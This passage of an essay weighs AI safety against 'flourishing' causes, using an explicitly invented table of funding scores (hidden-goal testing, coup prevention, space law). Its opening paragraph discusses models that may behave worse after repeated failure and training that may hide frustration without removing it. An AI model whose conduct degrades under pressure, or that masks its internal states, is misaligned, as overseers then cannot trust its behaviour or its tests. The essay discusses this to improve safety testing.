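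If the results hold up, safety tests should include models that have just failed repeatedly, because a model that behaves well at the start of a conversation may behave worse after an hour of rejection. Such tests would be useful even to someone with no interest in AI welfare. Developers could also reduce frustration without telling a model that it has feelings or rights, which avoids much of Suleyman's objection. Someone who cares about the model for its own sake would still want to know whether the training had removed the frustration or only its outward signs.

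### What overlap does to the argument

Defenders of flourishing-focused work often say that much of it also helps safety, so safety loses little when people do it. Ackva went further and doubted that many projects clearly serve only one aim. But if most of this work helps safety, safety funders already have a reason to pay for it, and there is less need for a separate field.

The scores in this table are invented. They give the good that each project does per $1 million through survival and through flourishing.

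| Project | Through survival | Through flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for hidden goals | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Space law | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A general campaign about AI and society | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If a donor moves $1 million from testing to preventing coups, the money's benefit to survival falls from ten units to six. If the donor moves it to space law instead, the benefit falls to zero. Critics who count every dollar spent outside AI safety as a complete loss to survival are therefore right about space law, but they overstate the loss from preventing coups.

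Preventing coups is the best project overall, but not the best for either aim alone. A donor who considers only survival will choose testing, and one who considers only flourishing will choose space law. Neither will fund work on coups unless they run out of options they rate higher. MacAskill thinks work on concentration of power gets far less support than AI safety. That would fit this pattern, but it could also be because funders think coups are hard to prevent. Someone therefore still needs to count the gains to flourishing, even if the two aims overlap a lot. With that much overlap, existing safety funders could do the counting, without a separate field.

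A project can also serve both aims but do less for each than two specialized projects would with the same money. Spending $2 million on the general campaign does eight units of good through survival and eight through flourishing, while spending $1 million on testing and $1 million on space law does ten through each.

The totals count a unit of good equally whether it comes from survival or flourishing. If someone thinks the flourishing scores are too high and halves them, testing beats preventing coups by 10.5 to 9.5. If they think the scores are too low and multiply them by four, space law beats preventing coups by 36 to 34. Preventing coups comes first for any multiplier between two thirds and three, so it is a good choice for people who are unsure within that range, but not for people who are confident the multiplier should be higher or lower.

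Cotton-Barratt's claim is stronger than anything in the table. He thinks mixed work is better than specialised work even at improving the future. Preventing coups would then score more than nine through flourishing, and space law could never come first, whatever the multiplier. If he is right, people who care only about the quality of the future should mostly choose projects that also make AI safer.
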